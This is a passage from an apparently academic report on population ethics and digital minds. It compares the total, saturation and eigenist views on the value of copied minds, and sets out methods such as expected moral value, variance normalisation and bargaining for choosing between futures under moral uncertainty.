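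Keeping the human share might still be unfair to digital minds with equal moral status and greater needs. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. One defence is that people are permitted to favour members of their own community, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. But digital assistants and colleagues might be more a part of that community than human strangers on the other side of the world.

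A better defence is that humans need more. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that many countries pay disability benefits without treating anyone else unfairly, so a government could pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. This answers the worry about equal payments but not the one about efficiency. If the aim is to give everyone equal benefits rather than equal payments, the money that keeps a human alive for a day might go to a digital mind that could live on it for a year.

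Protecting any human share would also require limits on copying digital minds, or the number with a claim on resources could grow without end. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such limits need not discriminate against digital minds. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict that too, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child first.

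## Whether copies of the same good life keep adding value

A limit on copying digital minds might prevent an enormous amount of value or almost none, depending on how much each extra copy adds. So far in this report, every copy has counted in full. A quadrillion minds at welfare level 100 add 10^17 to the total, whether they live a quadrillion different lives or all run the same program on the same inputs.

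There are two separate reasons to doubt that copies of the same good life keep adding value, and someone could accept either without the other. One is a claim about minds, that identical programs share a single experience, however many computers run them. The other is a claim about value, that repeating a good experience adds less each time, even if each program has its own experience. A commenter in the online discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks which claim explains why people hesitate to count an identical copy in full.

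### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) defines "Duplication" as the thesis that two brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences, which feel exactly alike. "Unification" is the thesis that they produce only one experience, so one of the brains is redundant. Bostrom leaves aside whether there would be one person or two.

Under unification, the High future could rank below the Human-only future. If its digital minds were exact copies in identical surroundings, and their single shared experience counted as one life, they would contribute 100 points instead of 10^17. The total would then be 490,000,000,100, just below the Human-only future's 500,000,000,000. The High future would also rank lower on the average and critical-level views.

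Unification applies only to exact copies, so a trivial change to each mind would restore the original ranking. MacAskill makes this point in a follow-up to Forethought's *The Saturation View*. Someone who combined Unification with the total view could fill the universe with almost identical lives, each with a slightly different shade of colour in the background.

Bostrom's case for Duplication rests mainly on what Unification would imply. Copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so no one could object to it on grounds of suffering. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact match for the victim's brain state existed anywhere else. And if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, random processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do, so on Unification nobody could cause or prevent any experience.

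Unification, the view that matching experiences count as one, would also undermine ordinary evidence. If the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 K, a few unlucky observers in a vast universe will still measure 3.1 K. Far more will measure 2.7 K, so our own reading of 2.7 K is evidence of the true temperature. Under unification, the mistaken readings would be as common as the correct ones. Bostrom adds that, if unification were true, your brain might produce experience only between 10:32 and 10:34 tonight, while it was in states found nowhere else.

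The philosopher Arnold Zuboff is the only defender of Unification whom Bostrom could find. *One Self* (Zuboff 1990) imagines you and your duplicate lying side by side while surgeons exchange your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to change places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person was in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, and that it doesn't matter for Duplication whether we say the brains moved or swapped their material.

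Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a conscious program and splitting every wire and component lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. Before the split, current could flow around a blockage in either half, so the halves worked as one machine. Afterwards, they could respond differently to different inputs, and Bostrom concludes that there are now two minds. On this view, an operator could double the number of happy minds without changing what any of them feels.

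Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. A computer's parts might follow the program only with some probability, yet happen to follow it perfectly on one run. Any level of reliability chosen as the point where experience suddenly appears would be arbitrary, so such a machine might produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. The quantity of a pain could fall from 1 to 0.3 without changing how it feels, just as there is less pain, but not milder pain, when one person suffers instead of two. Anyone who counts each copy at full value may therefore need to know how reliable the hardware is to work out the total.

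### Whether a second Alice is worth as much

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent asks what repetition is worth even if each copy has its own experience. He imagines a group of 21-year-olds dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Doctors can scan their brains before they die, and computers can then simulate the rest of each person's life in a rich virtual world. Nobody outside observes the simulations, and nobody inside knows about the others. We can either simulate N different people once each or simulate one of them, Alice, living exactly the same life N times.

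If each life is worth V, N copies of Alice and N different people are both worth N × V. Running the copies takes fewer resources, because it needs only one scan and engineers have to optimize only one program. Someone who gives every copy full value should therefore prefer the copies of Alice. Kent finds no good reason to care whether the copies run at the same time or one after another.

Kent describes two views on which copies add less value than different lives. On "replication futility", running Alice N times is worth no more than running her once. On "replication inferiority", the repeats are worth something, but less than N different lives. Kent finds it hard not to think that creating a billion identical Alices would be worse than creating a billion different people. But the usual explanation for diminishing value doesn't apply. An eleventh orange is worth less than the first because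 the person eating it has had enough oranges, whereas no Alice remembers the others. Fairness might explain the preference for different lives, since Alice would get N lives and the other patients none. That is a good reason to run the other patients, who already exist, but a weaker reason to create new minds instead of copies.

Any discount for copies has to cover near-copies too. If Alice's second life differed from her first only by a glitch that briefly changed one pixel in her vision, it could hardly be much more valuable than an exact copy. Kent imagines an AI instructed to create as many valuable lives as possible. If its designers told it only that exact copies don't count, it would probably run small variations on one life. The designers would need to specify how to measure the distance between two lives and how quickly value falls as lives become more alike.

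Kent warns that people might use such a measure to dehumanise groups whose lives look alike from outside, and suggests that a sensible measure might treat any two people alive today as infinitely far apart. Kent is less sure about two worker ants of the same species. A discount for similarity also strengthens the claims of a unique super-beneficiary, because it would reduce the value of human lives, which resemble one another, but not the value of the super-beneficiary's life.

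### Why standard theories favour identical lives

MacAskill argues in Forethought's April 2026 draft that almost every existing theory ranks a world of identical best lives above a varied one. The argument uses two principles. Under Pareto, one outcome is better than another with the same individuals if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Under Anonymity, two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same number of individuals at each welfare level.

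Suppose a world contains a sailor with welfare 100, a composer with 99 and a gardener with 98. Pareto implies that raising the composer and the gardener to 100 makes the world better. Anonymity implies that this improved world is as good as a world of three identical sailors at 100, because both contain three lives at 100. Three identical sailors are therefore better than the original sailor, composer and gardener. The same argument applies to a quadrillion lives, however small the differences in welfare.

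Both principles hold under the total, average and critical-level views. According to Forethought's summary, egalitarian views also favour the identical lives, because those lives are perfectly equal. Necessitarianism would rank the two worlds equally if all the minds in them were new.

Human societies have never faced this choice, because attempts to make people uniform have usually made them worse off as well. Software could make minds uniform without making them worse off. A civilisation could search for the design that produces the most value per unit of computing power, then copy it perfectly until it had used all the power available. In the example of the three designs, this was the best option on the total, average and critical-level views. If two designs tied for first place, a mixture of them would be permissible on these views but would not be better.

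A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that identical minds would have worse lives. If real friendships are part of a good life, a sailor who knows only copies of herself, or only simulated friends, is missing something important. The objection is plausible, but it may only mean that civilisations should copy whole communities. Kent allows for this by letting "Alice" stand for an entire simulated society. A universe full of copies of one flourishing Earth seems less bleak than a universe full of copies of one sailor, so part of the discomfort with copying probably comes from imagining limited, lonely lives.

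MacAskill thinks some discomfort remains. Suppose a moment of joy far beyond anything humans have known is very slightly less good than another moment that takes the same resources to create. On the standard theories, the best future might repeat the better moment endlessly and never include the other. MacAskill considers this a great loss, and compares it to choosing a very long life for oneself. Most people would prefer many different wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. A commenter discussing the Forethought follow-up on the LessWrong forum disagrees, and would choose the best experience every time if they had no memory of having had it before.

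### A map of possible experiences

The saturation view, which MacAskill developed with Tarsney, gives variety a value of its own. It starts with a map on which each point is a possible type of experience and similar types lie close together. Welfare is not part of the type, so two experiences of the same type can be good to different degrees. Each good experience adds intensity to its own point and to nearby points, in proportion to its welfare. A function φ then converts the intensity at each point into value. It rises with intensity, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. The value of a world is

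V = ∫ C(s) × φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) × φ(I⁻(s)) ds,

where I⁺(s) is the intensity of good experience at point s, I⁻(s) is the intensity of bad experience there, and C(s) is the most value that point can supply. The integrals add up these amounts over the whole map. The variable-value views of Hurka and Ng also level off, but they do so as the whole population grows. Here the levelling off happens separately in each region, so an unfamiliar kind of joy can add a lot of value even when the population is already enormous.

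Forethought's draft illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells represent types of experience with substantial welfare, and the central cell represents experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An outer experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. An experience in the middle of a side therefore reaches six cells, and one in a corner reaches four. A barely good experience reaches only the central cell. A cell with intensity x has value x / (x + 1), which is always less than 1.

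For example, if a world has 60 points of welfare, all of one side type, then six cells get 10 points each. Each cell is worth 10/11, so the world is worth about 5.45. The table compares this world with two others that have the same total welfare: one spreads it evenly over all eight outer types, and the other consists entirely of barely good experiences.

| Total welfare | One side type | Eight outer types | Barely good only |
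|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 | 0.98 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 | 0.998 |

The value of the uniform world stays below 6 however much welfare it contains, while the value of the varied one can approach 9. With only 0.6 points of welfare, variety makes almost no difference. MacAskill's follow-up stresses that a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first. The view is therefore much milder than replication futility, and it treats near-copies the same as exact ones.

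The view can rank the varied world higher only by rejecting both Pareto and Anonymity in their general forms. It keeps versions that apply only when the types of experience stay the same. Raising the composer's welfare is an improvement if she remains a composer, but it might not be if it turns her into a second sailor.

### Where barely good lives sit on the map

In the nine-cell model, barely good experiences are together worth less than 1, however many there are. A varied population of excellent experiences that scores 8 is therefore better than any population of barely good ones, so the model avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. The levelling step of the Mere Addition Paradox also fails, because a population of barely good lives can't contain all the variety of the excellent lives it replaces.

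This depends entirely on what MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, the assumption that barely good experiences cover little of the map. If they could belong to any of the eight outer types and spread in the same way, a large enough number of them could bring the score arbitrarily close to 9 and so outrank any given population of excellent lives.

MacAskill offers two defences. The first is that the map is only a way to organise our judgements about value. If a world of barely good lives seems a terrible loss compared with a world of wonderful ones, the map should give little value to whatever variety the barely good lives contain. The second is that barely good experiences seem to be less varied than very good ones. Riding a bicycle can be barely enjoyable, but a flash of creative insight can't be, and few experiences seem to exist only in a barely good form. Kent had already suggested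 that lives barely worth living might all be drab in the same way.

The first defence makes it hard to use the result as evidence for the view. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that MacAskill calibrates the structure to moral intuitions and admits that it has no basis in independent facts. This doesn't make the view inconsistent, but a structure designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion gives no new reason to reject that conclusion to someone who doubts that it is repugnant.

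The second defence's claim could be false. A LessWrong commenter suggests that the number of distinct experiences might grow like 2 to the power of the number of neurons. If so, 10^20 barely good lives could all differ in ways that matter. Engineers might also be able to build the same range of minds with less pleasure.

Lives with great joys and great pains cause a further problem, because a life that is barely good overall can include every kind of joy. MacAskill prefers to apply the view to experiences instead of whole lives, and accepts that this allows a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with such lives. In the nine-cell model, varied joys could approach 9 while pains of a single type subtracted less than 6. Enough minds with joys worth 1,000 and pains worth 999 could then outrank any excellent population that scored below 3. MacAskill doesn't find this repugnant, although these lives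 seemed the hardest to call good in the Low future.

Applying the view to whole lives would be worse in another way, because it would favour helping people with unusual lives over people with common ones, even if those with common lives were worse off and stood to gain more. One newsletter reader, who has an identical twin with a very similar life, asks whether this makes him less valuable than other people.

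### Rescoring the Low and High futures

The nine-cell model needs a different scale for populations as large as 10^15. Suppose a cell with an intensity of x points has value x / (x + K), so it reaches half its maximum value when x = K. Suppose also that all human lives belong to one corner type and that minds at level 1 count as barely good. The table gives the scores for a small K and a large K.

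| Future | K = 10^10 | K = 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 3.70 | 5.0 × 10^−9 |
| Low, with barely good minds only in the central cell | 3.77 | 1.0 × 10^−5 |
| Low, with barely good minds of all eight outer types | 9.00 | 1.0 × 10^−5 |
| High, with copies of a human-like mind | 4.00 | 1.0 × 10^−3 |
| High, with copies of a mind from the opposite corner | 6.77 | 1.0 × 10^−3 |
| High, with minds of all eight outer types | 9.00 | 1.0 × 10^−3 |

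With the small K, copies add little value. A quadrillion copies of a human-like mind at level 100 raise the score only from 3.70 to 4.00, whereas varied minds at the same level raise it to 9.00. If barely good minds occupy only the central cell, the score is the same whether or not they are copies. If they can be of every outer type, a quadrillion varied minds at level 1 score higher than a quadrillion copies at level 100.

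The Low future still ranks slightly above the Human-only one, because on this view adding barely good minds is never bad in itself. But the gain is too small to make up for a loss of more than about 13.5 points per human, whereas on the total view adding these minds could make up for the loss of all 50 points. Without the humans, the quadrillion minds at level 1 would score less than 1, far below the Human-only future.

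The small K also gives humans some protection against replacement. If the High future consists of copies of a mind very unlike ours, it scores 6.77 with the humans and 4.00 without them. Ten billion people would account for about 40% of the value, although they make up only one in every 100,000 lives. This protection disappears if the other minds live much as humans do.

With the large K, the ranking is the same as on the total view. The value of copies at level 100 is within 0.02% of the value of varied minds, and a quadrillion minds at level 1 again count for about 2,000 times as much as humanity. MacAskill favours such a version, on which value rises almost in proportion to welfare until similar experiences become extremely common. In one of the draft's examples, value gets more than halfway to the ceiling only with trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. On that scale, the saturation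 view would favour the Low future as strongly as the total view does, and variety would matter only in much larger populations.

MacAskill suggests that, over the very long term, even a future of joyful and diverse lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were variations on human ones. Beings who each chose the best life for themselves might end up living alike. If they cared about variety, they could all prefer an agreement to live differently from one another, so variety would be a public good that individual choices would undersupply.

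### Suffering that is already common

If the effect of bad experiences on the score levels off like that of good ones, extra suffering barely lowers the score once there is enough of it. Suppose a trillion minds suffer at −100 in the same way, their type is in a corner of the map, and K is 10^10. These minds lower the score by 3.998. Another 999 trillion like them lower it by less than 0.002. In a world with no happiness, adding 160,000 minds at level 100 would outweigh the extra 999 trillion in torment.

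A newsletter reader points out that, by the same reasoning, giving one person a single M&M could be better than giving any number of people perfect bliss, if nobody had ever tasted anything like the M&M and that kind of bliss was already common.

Letting bad experiences add up without limit would avoid the problem that extra suffering barely matters in a world that already contains a lot of it. But good experiences would still have a ceiling, so enough barely bad lives could outweigh any amount of bliss. A world with a vast number of blissful lives and a much larger number of barely bad ones could then rank below a world of pure torment. MacAskill considers the view's treatment of suffering the strongest argument against it. He also argues that the problem of extra suffering barely mattering affects any theory that limits how bad a world can be, if people use it to maximise expected value.

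With a larger K, additional suffering would less often count for little. With K at 10^20, the additional 999 trillion suffering minds would count for almost 999 times as much as the original trillion. But the view would then give almost no protection against barely good copies in a population of this size. Separate curves for good and bad experiences could soften this conflict, but would require a reason to treat the two differently. MacAskill has only a weak intuition that many different tortures are worse than the same amount of identical torture, so one variant of the view treats all bad experiences as a single type.

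### Similar lives elsewhere

Since value levels off, the value of a new mind depends on who else exists, which violates separability. The violation is narrower than on the average view, because only similar experiences affect a new mind's value. Extinct fish would make no difference to a choice between new digital minds unless those minds had fish-like experiences. MacAskill thinks the remaining cases are less strange. For example, if trillions of exact copies of ancient Egyptian society had already existed, that could be a reason to create something else.

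An infinite universe is harder to handle because every type of experience might already exist infinitely many times. Every point on the map would then be at its ceiling, and nobody could make the world any better. Bostrom rejected Unification partly because it had a similar consequence. MacAskill considers accepting this result, but leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. Another happy life would then add an infinitely small amount of value, enough to break ties, though any change in a region below its ceiling would count for infinitely more.

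### Whether variety has to benefit anyone

Thornley objects that nobody gains from the variety. To turn a world of identical best lives into a varied one, we have to make someone's life worse without making anyone else's better. MacAskill answers that the value lies in the pattern of lives, and that anyone who thinks art or nature has value apart from welfare must also allow changes that benefit no one. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it won't persuade someone who thinks welfare is all that matters.

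*The reified referent*, an essay that develops Thornley's objection, imagines two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, one has a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal. In another, both have the meal, and each person's welfare is the same as in the first world. The saturation view ranks the world with the massage higher, although neither person would care which world they were in. The essay concludes that the view counts the preference of an imaginary spectator.

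The essay acknowledges that one obvious reply is puzzling, namely that nobody experiences the total of everyone's welfare either. It answers that a sum only counts what individuals feel, whereas a discount for similarity depends on a relation that nobody feels. But this answer would also rule out caring about equality between the rooms. If it is better for people who never meet to have welfare levels of 6 and 6 than 2 and 10, then something besides the sum matters there too.

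A LessWrong commenter argues that if someone had a wonderful experience and then learned that a clone had had the same one last week, the experience would have been no less good. MacAskill can agree, because the view discounts what a copy's life adds to the world, not how good it is for the copy. The disagreement is about whether a life can be just as good for the copy and yet add less value to the world. People who value each life for the sake of whoever lives it have good reason to say that it can't.

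### Eigenism and redundant newcomers

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, limits the value of copies without ranking worlds from an impartial standpoint. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should care about each being's welfare in proportion to how much of the agent's own pattern that being carries. The pattern includes memories, values and relationships, and the agent can be a person, an AI or a whole community. The value of an outcome for an agent with pattern u is

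S = Σ c(i) × w(i),

where w(i) is the welfare of being i and c(i) is its connectedness to u, between 0 and 1. In the version that penalises redundancy, each piece of information in the pattern carries a fixed amount of credit, and everyone who holds that piece shares the credit equally.

If a thousand identical AIs are the only carriers of a pattern, each has a connectedness of one in a thousand, and together they count for as much as one. Making more copies therefore adds no value for the pattern (replication futility). Hendrycks compares shutting down 999 of them to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact. Once the copies have had different experiences, each holds something unique, so deleting one destroys more than deleting an identical copy would.

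Hendrycks applies the formula to a community that adds a vast number of barely happy strangers. The strangers share only generic information with the community, such as a common language, so they receive only part of the generic credit. Suppose generic information makes up 20% of the human community's pattern, and the ten billion humans hold all of it before anyone builds digital minds. The Human-only future then scores 50. In the Low future, the humans keep the distinctive 80%, which contributes 0.8 × 49 = 39.2. The digital minds receive almost all the generic credit and contribute about 0.2 × 1, for a total of 39.4. Adding more digital minds cannot raise their contribution above 0.2.

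Hendrycks concludes that adding such strangers is a loss, but the same formula gives 45.2 for the Middling future and 59.2 for the High one. The ranking is High, Human-only, Middling, Low, the same as on the average view with no background population. This is because newcomers who share generic credit with the humans raise the score if they live better than the humans and lower it if they live worse. Unlike on the average view, replacing humanity is a large loss under this formula. If the humans disappeared, the distinctive 80% would be lost and the High future would score only 20.

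Variety among the strangers would make no difference, because the formula counts only information that belongs to the community's pattern. A quadrillion different kinds of alien joy would score the same as a quadrillion copies of one joy. On the saturation view with a small K, by contrast, the different kinds could more than double the value of the world.

The limit also applies to strangers' pain. If people built a trillion digital minds at −100, the community's score would fall to 19.5, and if they built a quadrillion, it would fall to 19.2. Hendrycks presents eigenism as an account of what agents have reason to care about, and a community might well care less about strangers than about its own members. But the extra 999 trillion minds would each suffer as much as each of the first trillion, and their suffering would lower the score by only 0.3.

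## Choosing between futures when unsure which theory is right

Every theory so far has implications that many people find hard to accept, so a careful person could end up partly convinced by several of them. One way to choose between futures is then to treat doubt about moral theories like doubt about facts. A cyclist who thinks theft unlikely still locks the bike, because losing it would be much worse than the trouble of turning a key. Applying the same reasoning to theories, the expected moral value of an option is its value averaged over moral theories, weighted by one's credence (degree of confidence) in each. Greaves and Ord, who use the bike example, work out what this method implies about large populations.

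Suppose someone has 90% credence in necessitarianism and 10% in the total view. Compared with the Human-only future, the Low future gives ten billion people one point less welfare each, a total loss of 10^10 points, and adds 10^15 points of digital welfare. Necessitarianism counts only the loss, while the total view counts both. Low's advantage in expected moral value is therefore 0.1 × (10^15 − 10^10) − 0.9 × 10^10, or about 10^14, even though this person is 90% sure that Low is the worse of the two futures.

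### Finding a common unit

The calculation assumes that one point on the total view is worth one point on necessitarianism. Some philosophers think such comparisons make no sense, in which case expected moral value can't be calculated. Greaves and Ord describe three ways to defend comparisons. The first is to find cases where two theories agree and match their units there. Helping existing people is good on both the total view and necessitarianism, which differ only about whose welfare counts, so it is natural to give a point for an existing person the same value on both. The second is to equalise some measure of how widely the theories' values are spread, regardless of what the theories are about. The third is to claim that each theory has many versions, which rank outcomes identically but attach more or less importance to everything, and that people divide their credence among these versions.

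With the natural match, the total view outweighs necessitarianism about the Low future if a person's credence in the total view is more than about 1/100,000 of their credence in necessitarianism. For the High future, the threshold is about 1/10,000,000. If humans lost nothing, any credence in the total view would be enough, because necessitarianism would rank the futures equally.

### Why large populations favour some theories

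Greaves and Ord first consider adding one person whose life is good but below average. On the total view, the addition is worth the same however many people already exist. On the average view, it lowers the average by less and less as the existing population grows. Suppose someone gives 1% credence to the total view and 99% to the average view, and counts a point of the average as equal to a point of the total. If everyone else has a welfare level of 50, adding a mind at level 1 has positive expected moral value once more than about 4,850 people exist. Variable-value views work the opposite way, moving away from the total view as the population grows.

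Their other two cases are about the far future, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check.

In the extinction case, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, or 70 trillion future people in total. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The reduction is worth 700 million lives in expectation, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million. On the total view, the net gain is therefore 693 million lives, which is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. A credence in the total view slightly above 1% of one's credence in the person-affecting view is then enough to favour the sacrifice.

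In the space-settlement case, present people give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, has a tenth of Earth's population, and offers lives half as good. Together the settlements produce as much welfare as ten million generations on Earth, while present people lose a tenth of one generation's welfare. The stakes on the total view are therefore 100 million times those on the person-affecting view. With only ten settlements that each lasted a thousand years, the stakes on the total view would still be about 50 times as large.

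As the added population grows, the value at stake on the total view grows without limit, while the losses on the average, variable-value and person-affecting views that Greaves and Ord examine stay bounded. Any fixed, nonzero credence in the total view therefore eventually determines the ranking, provided the theories are compared in a common unit that doesn't change with population size. The total view would also outweigh the saturation view, whose value has a ceiling too. The average view may not conflict with the total view here, since with enough neutral animals in the background both rank the four futures the same way.

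A theory can avoid being outweighed only if the loss it assigns to a larger population also grows without limit. Critical-level views can meet this condition when the added lives are mediocre. So can person-affecting views that include the asymmetry, though Greaves and Ord's calculations do not cover these. Suppose one in a hundred of the Low future's minds lived at −50. The gain on the total view would be about 4.9 × 10^14, and the loss on necessitarianism with the asymmetry would be about 5 × 10^14. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of minds, so the total view would always need slightly more credence than its rival to prevail.

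### Several critical levels act like one

Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence among several critical levels, including the total view's level of zero, has the same effect as putting all of it in their average, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 10 has the same effect as 50% credence in a critical level of 2.

This average is the most important factor for the Low future. The table shows how much better or worse each digital future is than Human-only when a person splits their credence between the total view and a critical level of 10.

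| Share of credence in a level of 10 | Averaged level | Low compared with Human-only | High compared with Human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +1.0 × 10^15 | +1.00 × 10^17 |
| 5% | 0.5 | +5.0 × 10^14 | +9.95 × 10^16 |
| 10% | 1 | −1.0 × 10^10 | +9.90 × 10^16 |
| 20% | 2 | −1.0 × 10^15 | +9.80 × 10^16 |
| 50% | 5 | −4.0 × 10^15 | +9.50 × 10^16 |

Once the critical-level view's share of credence passes a tenth, the averaged critical level is above 1 and every mind in Low counts as a loss. Someone four times as confident in the total view as in the critical-level view should regard Low as a disaster, with a value about as far below zero as the total view alone would put it above zero. Adding necessitarianism or the average view to the mixture hardly changes the numbers.

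Greaves and Ord expect such reversals to be uncommon in the cases they consider, because people in a long human future would probably have welfare above any plausible average of critical levels, but they allow that mediocre lives could reverse the conclusion. Uncertainty about theories therefore supports a vast digital population only if its lives are clearly good.

### Tiny credences and tiny probabilities

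Letting a theory determine your choice when you are almost sure it is false can look fanatical. Greaves and Ord compare this with Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger promises any finite reward you name in return for your wallet. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if you name a large enough reward, the expected value of handing over the wallet is positive.

They think their extinction and settlement cases are more like insuring a house, which is sensible even if a claim is unlikely. Many serious philosophers accept the total view, so a credence in it below about 1% would be hard to justify. At 1%, the total view easily outweighs necessitarianism about Low, so the argument doesn't depend on a credence as small as one in a million. The reply is reasonable at that scale, but the probability that a theory is right must be multiplied by the probability that the plan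 succeeds. If the future could contain 10^52 minds at level 1, a credence of one in 10^20 in the total view and a one in 10^20 chance of success would still give an expected gain of 10^12, a hundred times what humans give up. If a method never lets doubts this strong affect the choice, something is wrong with the method.

The method also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, it prefers some population of lives barely above the averaged critical level, even if one's combined credence in all critical-level views is tiny. Greaves and Ord consider this a much better reason to reject the method than their realistic cases, though they think it supports changing the method only for cases with extreme stakes and tiny probabilities. They say that rejecting the method outright would not be unreasonable.

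In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss theories with infinite stakes. If lying is infinitely wrong according to one theory, maximizing expected value rules out a lie that would save ten lives, however small our credence in that theory. But failing to save them might be infinitely wrong according to another theory, and the expected value is then undefined. They reply that infinite stakes cause the same trouble under uncertainty about facts, so the best solution for factual uncertainty will probably work for moral uncertainty too. This defends the comparison between the two kinds of uncertainty but doesn't solve the problem.

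### When the unit decides the answer

The choice of unit looked natural when comparing the total view with necessitarianism, but it looks arbitrary when comparing the total and average views. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if the stakes are set equal on these two views in a world with one person, the total view will determine almost every real decision about population. If they are set equal in worlds with 10^100 people, the average view will. The table applies this to Low and Human-only with no background population. Each row gives a population size at which raising everyone by one point counts equally on both views.

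| Population at which the views agree | Low's loss on the average view, in total-view points | Credence the total view needs, relative to the average view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1 to 20 trillion |
| 10^10 | 4.9 × 10^11 | 1 to 2,000 |
| 10^15 | 4.9 × 10^16 | 49 to 1 |
| 10^100 | 4.9 × 10^101 | 5 × 10^86 to 1 |

This is compatible with Greaves and Ord's result, which fixes the unit first and then lets the population grow. For a population of any given size, some choice of unit gives the opposite answer.

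Matching theories by what they agree on can still leave two ways to put them on a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as animal welfare but has some credence that they count equally. If they count equally, animals could matter far more than this person supposed, or humans could matter far less.

The same ambiguity arises for digital minds. Suppose a person-affecting theory counts a point for an existing human as a million points for a new mind. It then ranks Low below Human-only by 9 × 10^15. If a rival theory counts everyone equally by raising new minds to the human value, it ranks Low higher by about 10^21, and it needs only about 1/110,000 as much credence as the person-affecting theory to make Low the better choice overall. If it instead lowers humans to the value of new minds, it ranks Low higher by only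 10^15 and needs nine times as much credence as the person-affecting theory. MacAskill and colleagues consider both versions of the rival theory legitimate, so a person would have to divide their credence between them.

### Theories that leave futures unranked

Expected moral value can be calculated only if every theory assigns numbers to outcomes. Greaves and Ord therefore set aside theories that don't rank every pair of outcomes, including Bader's, and theories that rank outcomes in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. They call this a serious restriction. It excludes strong person-affecting views and critical-range views, which are among the main alternatives to the total view.

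When a theory leaves some options unranked, MacAskill and colleagues suggest completing its ranking in every way that fits the comparisons it does make. One option is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every completion. This works fairly well for a critical range. Suppose someone has a credence of 95% in the total view and 5% in a critical range from 0 to 10, and treats each level in the range as one way to complete the ranking. The credence-weighted average level then ranges from 0 to 0.5, so Low ranks above Human-only. With equal credences, the average ranges from 0 to 5, and Low and Human-only are unranked. High is better than Human-only in both cases.

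Bader's view leaves a much larger gap, because a completed version of it could make High better or worse than Human-only by any amount. Some versions would outweigh all the other theories, even if one's credence in Bader's view were tiny. MacAskill and colleagues call this infectious incomparability. They propose giving the completed versions no common unit with other theories and equalising their spread instead.

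### Giving theories equal influence

MacAskill and colleagues recommend normalising theories by their variance when the theories have no common unit. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. To normalise a theory, one subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A theory that ranks everything equally has no influence on a decision, and they show that the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that. Giving every theory the same standard deviation therefore gives equally credible theories equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this works better than equalising the gap between each theory's best and worst options, which gives too much influence to theories that sort almost everything into two extreme groups.

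If the four futures are the only options and a person gives the four theories equal credence, the average normalised scores are 1.07 for High, 0.10 for Human-only, −0.30 for Middling and −0.87 for Low. If one point were instead treated as equal on every theory, Middling would come second. Normalising also greatly raises the credence the total view needs to determine the ranking. For Low to rank above Human-only, the total view would need 94 times as much credence as necessitarianism, compared with a hundred-thousandth as much without normalising.

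The result depends on which options are available. If Middling and High were not available, Low would rank first as long as the total view had even slightly more credence than necessitarianism. Normalising over all possible options would avoid this dependence, but someone would have to decide what those options are and how much weight each one gets.

### Following one favourite theory

A person could avoid the problem of units by acting on the theory they find most credible. Suppose their credences are 30% in necessitarianism, 28% in the total view, 22% in the average view and 20% in the critical-level view. They would choose Human-only, although they are 70% confident that High is better. If they then noticed that their 30% was divided equally between presentism and necessitarianism, the total view would become the most credible and they would choose High, without having changed their mind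 about anything. Greaves and Ord object that the method depends on how one counts theories, and that it ignores what the second most credible theory implies, however close the credences are or however much is at stake.

### Bargaining between theories

Another approach imagines a representative for each theory and asks what they would agree to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a solution by the mathematician John Nash. For two theories, it selects the option that maximises

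(V₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (V₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the option's values on the two theories, d₁ and d₂ are the values if the representatives fail to agree, and p₁ and p₂ are the person's credences. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million doesn't change which option wins, so the method needs no common unit.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives a representative of each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory. In the paper's example, Jane's credence is split equally between the total view and anti-natalism, which opposes having children. If each representative spends half of Jane's savings separately, one funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both would rather fund bed nets against malaria than achieve nothing, so they agree to spend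 all the savings on bed nets.

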